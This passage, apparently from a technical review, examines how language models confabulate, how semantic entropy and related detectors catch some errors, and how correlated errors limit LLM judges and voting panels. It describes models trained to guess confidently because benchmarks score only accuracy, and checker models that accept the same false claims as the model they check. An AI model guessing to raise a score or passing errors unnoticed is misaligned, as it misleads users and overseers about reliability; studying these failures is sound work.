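which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The preprint prints it as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) At 75% confidence, the model gains 0.75 points and loses 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 on average, so answering and abstaining are equally good.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
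|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Each entry is the expected score for answering, so a model should abstain wherever it is negative.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

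This establishes that the incentive exists, but it is less clear how strongly developers respond to it. Google and OpenAI publish their scores on several of the ten benchmarks, which suggests that the scores matter to them. But OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so accuracy cannot have been the only consideration. Kalai and colleagues also have not shown that new scoring rules would change how companies train their models.

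### Whether confabulation is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala's result that language models must hallucinate applies only to calibrated models. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations as "inevitable only for base models". Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and replies "I don't know" when neither the database nor the calculator provides an answer. If the database is correct, the program never states anything false.

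The program is consistent with the theorem because its δ is large. Suppose the training text always answers a birthday question with a date and the program always abstains. Then δ is 1, its largest possible value, and the theorem's lower bound on the error rate falls below zero. To avoid errors on facts it cannot learn, a model must depart from the distribution of its training text. It could still report its confidence accurately, since δ depends on how often the model produces various texts, not on whether statements such as "I am 80% sure" are reliable.

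Post-training can also break calibration in a harmful way. In a talk about this work, Vempala argued that treating "I don't know" as an error destroys calibration and encourages confident guessing. The theorem therefore no longer applies to such a model, but the model is no more truthful.

A system can also avoid confabulating by looking facts up. The once-seen theorem covers only the information in the training examples, and a system that finds a birth record gains information they lack. But some facts are recorded nowhere, searches can fail, and the system may not search at all. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. Each either could not search or did not, and all three gave wrong answers: "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

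Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use the theory of computation to make a broader claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a language model as a computable function, one that a program can calculate for every input. In their formal world, each input has exactly one correct output, and a model hallucinates if it gives a different output for even one input.

Their proof uses diagonalisation, the technique with which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. They make one list of every model, at every stage of its training, and another of every possible question. They define the correct answer to the first question as something the first model does not output, the correct answer to the second as something the second model does not output, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely often, they define the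 correct answer to question n as something that none of the first n models outputs. The hundredth model then fails on question 100 and every later question.

The proof is valid, but its "correct" answers are correct only because it defines them to differ from what the models output, regardless of facts about the world. The theorem shows that no single model can match every conceivable answer key, which does not imply that any model must be wrong about proteins or birthdays. The simplest version also counts an abstention as an error whenever the answer key contains something else, even though an abstention asserts nothing false.

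The theorem also does not show how often errors occur. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a slightly stronger version of it, in which a question may have several acceptable answers. The paper then proves that the probability of an error can still be made as small as desired, given a suitable training method, enough accurate data and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs will be.

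The two results are compatible because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. For example, suppose a question has a 1 in 2 chance of being one character long, a 1 in 4 chance of being two characters long, and so on. Infinitely many questions are longer than 20 characters, but their total probability is about one in a million. A model could get all of them wrong and users would rarely see these errors.

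Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm. That is a fair reply to Xu and colleagues, but it gives little reassurance about rare facts. Suzuki and colleagues' guarantee requires enough good data, and no such data exist for a measurement that was published once or never. Because of this requirement, they set aside Kalai and Vempala's result, which concerns training data that differ from the real world.

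Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) still use the stronger reading of the computability argument. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, they repeat the diagonal proof and conclude that models free of hallucination are mathematically impossible. They add an argument from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. Their version lets a model answer only "yes" or "no", so any model must be wrong infinitely often. A model that could also reply "I cannot determine this" would answer the hard cases incompletely, but not falsely.

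Avoiding errors does make a model less useful. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. The calculator with a database is an extreme case of the latter. Confabulation is therefore avoidable in principle, but how much a model confabulates in practice depends on how many useful answers its developer is willing to give up.

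### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. It defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those on which it abstained. The firm's "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

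All four are recent models from leading companies and are judged on much the same benchmarks. A range from 4% to 59% suggests that neither pre-training nor popular benchmarks determine how often a finished model guesses.

The figure is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are false. To get that share, one also needs the model's accuracy. If A is the share of questions answered correctly and h is the hallucination rate, then

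share of answers that are false = h(1 − A) / (A + h(1 − A))

The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% on the same test. The model did not correctly answer 43% of the questions, and it gave a wrong answer to 86% of those, or 37% of all questions. Of the answers it gave, about 39% were false, which is less than half the reported hallucination rate.

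A model can also have a low hallucination rate and still give unreliable answers. Applied to the SimpleQA results above, the same calculation gives GPT-5-mini a hallucination rate of only 25%, but 57% of its answers were wrong because it could answer so few of the questions correctly.

The rate also leaves out lucky guesses, because they count as correct answers. It does not separate confabulations from learned misconceptions, since both appear as wrong answers. Because each model's rate covers only the questions that model missed, a more accurate model is judged on a smaller and probably harder set. A scientist would need to know how often a model's answers are false on questions in the relevant field when it has its usual search tools.

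### What abstaining costs

A model that abstains more often withholds some right answers as well as wrong ones. For example, GPT-5-mini answered almost every SimpleQA question when the instructions said that only correct answers would earn credit and asked for a best guess. It got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Without that instruction, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. By abstaining more often, it gave up about 6 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 56 wrong ones. A little under 10% of the guesses it withheld would have been right.

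The trade-off can be less favourable for models that know more. Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer every question twice and judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system abstained. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by about a point.

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
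|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Pro lost about one right answer for every two wrong ones it avoided, while GPT-5 lost one for every four. The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the penalty, the check improved the score of every model at every penalty. (With no penalty, it chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

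When the models were told the penalty but run without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but still answered too many questions they were likely to get wrong.

Training may do better than instructions. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared two training approaches on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, using a scoring rule equivalent to the one above. One approach rewards the model separately for right answers, abstentions and errors, and the other trains a second component to decide which answers to release.

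As a baseline, the team asked the original model whether its proposed answer was true and converted its response into a probability. They released the answer only if the probability exceeded the required confidence, either 65% or 85%. The alternative was a selector, a copy of the model with a small set of additional weights. The team trained it on 8,000 answers to 2,000 trivia questions, with each answer marked right or wrong.

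On 2,000 new questions from the same collection, TriviaQA, the baseline answered 20.2% and was wrong on 23.0% of those. The selector answered 30.9% and was wrong on 14.5% of its answers. Per 100 questions, the baseline gave about 16 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and the selector about 26 right and 4 wrong. Better judgement of which answers to trust thus recovered many right answers that the baseline had withheld, though the selector still withheld an answer to more than two thirds of the questions.

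Training the model itself by reinforcement learning brought no consistent improvement. The runs were small, each using 504 questions and a single machine. Terven and colleagues do not treat them as a fair test of larger projects such as TruthRL, which used different data and graded answers differently. The finding is probably a poor guide to what a large company could achieve.

Other work suggests that models already have some of the information they need to abstain. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They gave the models answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as questions about a passage that does not contain the answer. Before a model produced its first token, they compared its highest score for any token that would begin an abstention with its highest score for any other token.

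The gap between these scores separated the two kinds of question fairly well. Given one question of each kind, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time on average. But the models still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The team traced the preference to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. Components in earlier layers built up a tendency to answer, and later ones pushed towards abstaining, often too weakly to reverse that tendency.

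Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small program to decide, from the activity of those components, whether to answer or abstain. It chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preference did. Encouragingly, it reduced errors while also cutting needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. But a question that nobody could answer from the given passage is different from a question about a fact that one model lacks, and a model may be able to recognise the first kind from the wording alone.

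Terven and colleagues also applied their selector, without adjustment, to 500 factual questions from a different collection, NQ-Open. It did better than the baseline but still scored worse than a system that never answered. A selector trained on general trivia may therefore fail on specialist scientific questions unless someone first tests and adjusts it on such questions.

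## Detecting confabulation by asking the same question many times

Comparing a model's answers to the same question requires no answer key, so it also works on questions that nobody has settled. Terven and colleagues, by contrast, needed 8,000 answers marked right or wrong to train their selector. Differences among the answers are often a sign that the model lacks information. The best-known measure of these differences is semantic entropy, which flagged the STARD10 answers. Farquhar and colleagues gave the main account of it in 2024, building on a 2023 paper by three of the same researchers.

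### How semantic entropy works

A program samples about ten answers to one question from a language model and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" entails "Sotorasib targets a KRAS protein", but the reverse does not hold, so these answers go into different groups. Another language model judges entailment. Given the question as well as the answers, it can match "KRAS G12C" with a full sentence that means the same thing. The program compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

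It then calculates the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

SE = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

P(C) is the probability of group C, and the sum runs over all the groups. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a model answers "What is the target of sotorasib?" ten times, and six answers correctly name KRAS G12C, three name KRAS G12D and one names EGFR, a different protein involved in cancer.

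| Meaning | Answers | P(C) | −P(C) log P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. If all ten answers named G12C, they would form one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy would be 0 regardless of wording. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, 2.30 nats. An older measure, naive entropy, treats every wording as a separate answer, so it can be high even when only the phrasing varies.

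The user chooses a threshold, and the system flags every question that scores above it. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the split answers and pass the unanimous ones. But no single threshold suits every question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that yes-or-no questions tend to have low semantic entropy because so few meanings are possible. With two possible answers, the score cannot exceed 0.69, even if the model guesses at random.

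The example uses the "discrete" version, in which P(C) is the share of answers in group C. The standard version adds up the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in each group, then rescales the totals to sum to 1. Long answers have lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies in a number below 1, so Farquhar and colleagues average over the tokens first. They acknowledge that this correction has little theoretical justification. The discrete version performed about as well, and it works with commercial models whose probabilities are hidden.

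Semantic entropy gives one score for the whole question. In the example it is 0.90 whether the user sees "G12C" or "G12D", so flagging the question withholds the right answer along with the wrong ones. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul and colleagues, 2023) scores one answer at a time by checking whether the other samples support or contradict it (Li, Fang and colleagues, *OpenHalDet*, 2026). "G12C" would therefore look safer than "G12D", because more of the samples agree with it.

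### Checking a longer passage

A paragraph usually makes several claims, and two versions of it may agree on some and differ on others. Generating each sentence again does not solve this. One version might turn next to a person's family and another to the person's career, which reveals uncertainty about the order of the text and not about the facts. Farquhar and colleagues instead reconstruct questions that the passage might have answered:

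1. A language model splits the passage into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, with the preceding part of the passage in its context.
4. The program calculates the semantic entropy of those three answers together with the original claim.
5. It averages the six scores to give one score for the claim.

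For example, if a passage says a biologist was born in Leeds, one question might be "In which city was she born?" If the new answers were York, Hull and Bristol, the score would be high.

The team tested this on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Semantic entropy separated true from false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Most of the procedure's errors came from questions that did not target the claims well.

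The method also takes a lot of computation. Checking each claim requires 18 new answers, so an average biography, with about seven claims, requires nearly 130. A scientific paper with several hundred claims would require thousands.

### How well it separates right from wrong answers

Researchers usually report a detector's performance as its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right answer. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

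Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for naive entropy. A method called P(True) reached 0.698. It shows the model its sampled answers, asks whether its main answer is true, and uses the probability of "true" as the score. A classifier they trained on the models' internal activity reached 0.687. All six models, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, are now old.

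A detector with an AUROC of 0.79 still misses many errors. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. A threshold halfway between their centers would catch about 72% of the wrong answers and reject about 28% of the right ones. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the system accepts 57 wrong answers and 573 right ones. The error rate falls from 20% among all answers to about 9% among accepted ones, but the system also rejects 227 right answers. Real scores do not follow exact bell curves, but the size of the trade-off is probably realistic.

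These results cover wrong answers of every kind, including those a model repeats each time, so they understate how well the method detects errors that vary. Farquhar and colleagues also infer that arbitrary errors are a major category of error, because semantic entropy beat a classifier that could in principle learn to spot other kinds. That inference is weak because the classifier had only 400 training examples from each set of questions and may have learned too little.

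The method still works on somewhat newer models. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, tested their own version on Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B. With five samples per question, its AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 across four sets of questions.

Semantic entropy's lead over other methods is less secure. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) compared semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT with a classifier trained on the models' internal activity, using four models and five languages, and the classifier did best. It had about 2,000 training examples per set of questions, which may partly explain why it outperformed the one in the earlier study. The team also grouped answers by the similarity of their sentence encodings instead of by entailment, which could easily put "KRAS G12C"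 and "KRAS G12D" in the same group.

The same study found that the models made many more mistakes in languages with little training text, such as Bengali and Urdu, than in English, but the detectors' performance often fell only a fraction as much as the models' accuracy.

Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions and found that the best choice depended on the task and the model. Methods that use a model's internal activity scored highest but did not reliably beat simpler methods. A scientist would therefore need to test any of these detectors on questions from the relevant field before using it.

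### Cheaper versions

Generating ten extra answers to every question makes a system much slower and more expensive to run. Taking fewer samples gives a crude score. With two samples, the discrete version of the score can only be 0 if the answers agree or 0.69 if they differ, and two matching answers do not prove that a third would match.

Ciosek and colleagues at Spotify allow for answers that the model has not yet given. Their program learns from 200 practice questions how many different meanings to expect, then updates its estimate of the entropy after each sample. It also uses the probability of each answer, which makes even a single sample informative. If the model produced "KRAS G12C" with a probability of 0.95, all other meanings share at most 0.05, so the entropy must be low. The program can keep sampling until its estimate is precise enough.

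On average, this version needed 59% as many samples as the original to reach the same AUROC. The gain is largest with few samples. For Llama 3.2 on trivia questions, this version's AUROC with two samples was 0.768, compared with 0.699 for the discrete version. With five samples, it was 0.792, compared with 0.775.

Kossen and colleagues avoid sampling extra answers for each new question. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. They sampled ten answers to each of many questions, labelled each question as having high or low semantic entropy, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from one hidden state. Training the probe doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer. It works almost as well on the hidden state from just before the model starts to answer,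 so a system could decline a question before generating an answer.

To check that the probe responds to uncertainty and not to an accidental feature of the questions, the team gave Llama 2 7B background passages containing the answers. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data included no questions with passages.

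On unfamiliar kinds of question, these probes detected errors better than probes trained directly on right and wrong answers, by 0.02 to 0.11 AUROC depending on the model. They did not perform as well as full sampling, and they require access to hidden states, which outside users of commercial models usually lack.

### Wrong answers that stay the same

If all ten answers wrongly say that sotorasib targets KRAS G12D, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. The method therefore does not detect systematic errors, including confabulations that repeat the same guess. An estimate of semantic entropy that takes less computation has the same weakness.

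In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such errors are in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion weights. They sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Repeated sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. However, the team sampled at temperature 0.5, and some of the self-consistent errors would probably vary at temperature 1, which Farquhar and colleagues used.

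Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the only errors in the test were ones that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when the only errors were self-consistent. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition, since the team selected these errors for their lack of variation. The results for a probe trained to recognise wrong answers from hidden states are more informative. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.86 to 0.96 down to 0.75 to 0.86, which suggests that hidden states still carry some sign of a repeated error, but a weaker one. Adding a second model's hidden states helped, because different models often repeat different errors.

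Rewarding preferred answers during post-training can make a model's answers more uniform. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers per question from Qwen3-14B and found that all ten fell into one group for 1.0% of questions with the base version and 28.5% with the finished version. In a larger test of 790 TruthfulQA questions, the figure was 40%. On those questions, semantic entropy is 0 and cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. The spread of probabilities at each token, which requires no extra samples, did slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.603.

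A model should also give ten matching answers when it knows the answer, so the 40% is not an error rate. TruthfulQA is a hard case for the method because it tests whether models imitate common misconceptions. The figure also depends heavily on how the program groups the answers. Liu's 40% comes from comparing pairs of neighbouring words, while comparing sentence encodings gives 79%.

Post-training does not have to cause this effect. In Tulu 3, a model with a different training recipe, only 0.5% of questions produced a single group. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) proposes another possible remedy, which is to train models to give more varied answers so that detectors have more information to use.

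Asking twice, the simplest kind of repeated sampling, has the same limit with more capable models. In the test by Kalai and colleagues described in the previous section, when GPT-5 gave the same answer twice, that answer was wrong about a quarter of the time.

### False claims that lead to more false claims

In a long answer, each claim becomes part of the context for the next. If a model wrongly writes that a physicist trained as a chemist, a chemistry prize it invents later will fit that error. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied this effect in 11 open models with up to 32 billion weights. A Claude model split most of the answers into claims and searched the web for evidence for each one. Chakrabarti did not check its verdicts against human judgements.

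The main measure is relative risk, here the chance that a claim is unsupported when the previous claim was unsupported, divided by the chance when the previous claim was supported. For the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, 80% of claims were unsupported after an unsupported claim and 74% after a supported one, a relative risk of 1.08. For the model with 8 billion weights, the figures were 50% and 29%, a relative risk of 1.71. These results cover only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, to reduce the influence of topics that a model had learned nothing about. Without that restriction, the relative risk was 1.28 for the smaller model and 2.85 for the larger one.

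Part of the remaining link may reflect difficulty, because neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure part of a subject. Chakrabarti therefore ran an experiment on six models. A program narrowed the smaller model's choice of tokens at points where its predictions for the next token differed strongly from a larger model's. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. Widening the choice instead had little or no benefit in the Qwen3 and OLMo models. This is good evidence that the sampling of tokens affects how many false claims follow, though it does not isolate the effect of one false claim on the next. The percentages are also optimistic, because Chakrabarti chose the best of several settings for each model after seeing the results.

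The paper's results show that larger models generally start out far more accurate, although its abstract opens with "Bigger language models are less reliable". The table compares the smallest and largest Qwen3 models. The end-of-answer rates are calculated from the starting rate and the relative rise that Chakrabarti reports.

| Test | Unsupported claims, 0.6 billion weights (start → end) | Unsupported claims, 32 billion weights (start → end) |
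|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 97% → 99% | 14% → 45% |
| Questions on many topics | 63% → 72% | 11% → 28% |
| Subjects from real chatbot conversations | 89% → 92% | 45% → 85% |

The larger model's error rate rises much more over the course of an answer, but it is still lower at the end in all three tests. The small model's rate is already 97%, so it can hardly rise. Even after an unsupported claim, only 50% of the 8-billion-parameter model's next claims were unsupported, compared with 80% of the smallest model's. The finding is therefore that accuracy declines faster within an answer as models grow, which is narrower than the misleading summary that larger models are "less reliable".

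That decline is still a serious problem, because in the third test it removed most of the large model's advantage. Larger models also weren't always more accurate. At the end of answers, the 14-billion-parameter model had a lower error rate than the 32-billion one in two of the three tests. None of the models ran in reasoning mode, and none was a leading commercial model, so the pattern may not hold for the systems that most scientists use.

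Follow-on errors also received lower semantic entropy scores. In the four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion weights, Chakrabarti compared the false claim that began each run of false claims with those that directly followed it. The follow-on errors scored 28% to 34% lower on average. There were nearly four times as many of them (10,900 against 2,858), and the ratio was about 6 to 1 in the smallest model and 2 to 1 in the largest.

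Chakrabarti's explanation is that a model's measurable uncertainty is brief. Where a false claim begins, the probabilities are spread over many possible tokens. Once the model picks one, the next tokens only have to fit it, and the spread falls halfway back to normal within a single token. The model's disagreement with a larger one lasts longer, taking three to five tokens to fall by half, but a detector that uses only the smaller model's output cannot measure it.

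The low scores may also be partly due to the design of the test. Chakrabarti compared each claim with 25 complete new answers to the original prompt and sorted them by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. If a model invents a detail that none of the 25 answers mentions, they all count as neither and the score is 0. Follow-on claims may well contain more details of this kind.

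Farquhar and colleagues avoid that problem in their method for long passages by asking about each claim directly. But they also put the preceding text, including any false claims, into the model's context, so the new answers may agree with one another because they all build on the same error. Chakrabarti did not test that version, but argues that detecting such errors requires a reference outside the model.

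## How much an extra checker adds when errors are shared

If a model repeats the same wrong answer, asking it again will not expose the mistake. A common remedy is to have a different model check the answer or several models vote on it. How much this helps depends on how accurate the checkers are and how often they make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are hard to notice because two checkers that accept the same false claim appear to confirm each other.

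### From one checker to two

The residual error rate of a single checker depends on how many claims are false, how many of those it catches and how many true claims it rejects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and a checker catches 80% of the false claims and rejects 10% of the true ones. It accepts 20 false claims and 810 true ones, so 2.4% of the 830 accepted claims are false.

Suppose a second checker is equally accurate, and a claim is accepted only if both checkers accept it. If their errors are independent, the second checker catches 16 of the remaining 20 false claims and rejects 81 more true ones. That leaves 4 false claims among the 733 accepted, a residual error rate of about 0.5%. If the second checker makes exactly the same errors as the first, the rate stays at 2.4%.

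Real pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula. If the checkers accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, then

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap. The table applies the formula to the example, assuming the same correlation for errors on true claims.

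| Correlation between errors | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.0 | 729 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 745 | 1.0% |
| 0.4 | 10.4 | 761 | 1.3% |
| 0.6 | 13.6 | 778 | 1.7% |
| 1 (identical) | 20.0 | 810 | 2.4% |

At a correlation of 0.4, the second checker removes about 10 false claims instead of 16. At every correlation below 1, it also rejects about five true claims for each false one it removes.

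Shared errors increase the share of false claims that both checkers miss by a larger factor when the checkers are good. If two checkers each miss 30% of false claims, a correlation of 0.4 between their misses roughly doubles the share that both miss, from 9% to 17%. If each misses only 5%, the same correlation multiplies that share by more than eight, from 0.25% to 2.15%.

### The jury theorem and effective votes

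Many systems take a majority vote instead of requiring every checker to agree. The argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is more likely than not to be right on a yes-or-no question, and the voters' errors are independent, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as voters are added. For example, if each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three voters and 90% with nine. But if all nine make the same mistakes, their majority is right only 70% of the time.

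Researchers usually measure this loss with a formula from survey statistics:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges, ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, and n_eff is the number of "effective" votes. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If n measurements are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. If every pair has correlation ρ instead, the average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, the same as the average of n_eff independent measurements.

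Nine judges with a correlation of 0.4 therefore count as 9/4.2, or about 2.1, independent votes. As the panel grows, the effective number of votes, n_eff, approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand such judges would count as fewer than 2.5.

The formula is only an approximation for voting because, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out, it describes the averaging of standardised errors. It measures how redundant a panel is, but cannot by itself predict how often the majority will be right.

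### Panels against their best member

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model classified 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

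Kohli marked each verdict as right or wrong and calculated the correlation between every two judges. The average was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs. In a simulation with the same error rates but independent errors, it was right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% with independent errors.

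Kohli repeated the test on two more collections of sentences and on RewardBench, where the judges choose the better of two answers. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, made a similar comparison with 15 models and 305 multiple-choice questions.

| Test | Judges | Best single judge | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
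| SNLI | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| RewardBench | 9 | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |

Matching the best judge is a high bar for a vote, because nobody can identify that judge without an answer key. The vote did beat a judge picked at random, which would average 67.5% accuracy on the MNLI pairs and about 75% on the law questions. Someone who already knows which model is strongest in a field would probably do better to use it alone than to let weaker models outvote it.

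Some of what Kohli counts as errors may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed.

In the Colombian test, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively contain the answers but that voting cannot recover them. The 98.4% figure is weak evidence for this, because at least one of 15 models guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time. Some shared failures came from the questions. A few asked about a document the models had not received, and one contained a misprint.

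A panel can still be useful when its judges have low independence. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges to check product labels for online shops. Their average correlation was 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge.

### Judges that share the author's mistakes

The same problem arises when one model checks another's work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%, but even unrelated models should exceed that because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options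 per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after the team allowed for company and design. As models improve, checkers may therefore become more accurate but also share more errors.

The team then used models as judges, with each judge's own answers serving as the answer key for grading the other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. The overrating was especially large for models from the judge's own company. A laboratory that uses one model to write and a closely related model to check should therefore expect the measured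 error rate to be too low.

These studies count errors on true and false claims together, but the residual error rate depends most directly on the false claims that checkers miss. Zhou and Lin (2026) measured these misses separately in *JuryProbe*. They changed a number or a name in each of a set of true statements, then asked three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B) to accept or reject the altered statements without looking anything up. The correlation between the models' misses was 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names.

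All three models accepted the same false statement 3 times as often as independence predicts when a number was changed and 18 times as often when a name was changed. The correlations between the models' errors are nearly equal in the two cases, so the gap probably arises because the models missed fewer of the changed names, and a given correlation has a larger relative effect when misses are rare. The common safeguard of sending a claim to a person when the models disagree does not catch errors that all of them accept.

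### How many errors models find in scientific text

The worked example assumed a checker that catches 80% of false claims. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026) tested a basic version of the task on 1,001 highly rated answers from r/AskScience, a moderated science forum on Reddit. A language model made each answer false by reversing a statement or replacing a term, such as "your DNA" with "your RNA". Human annotators kept only false answers that were coherent and relevant.

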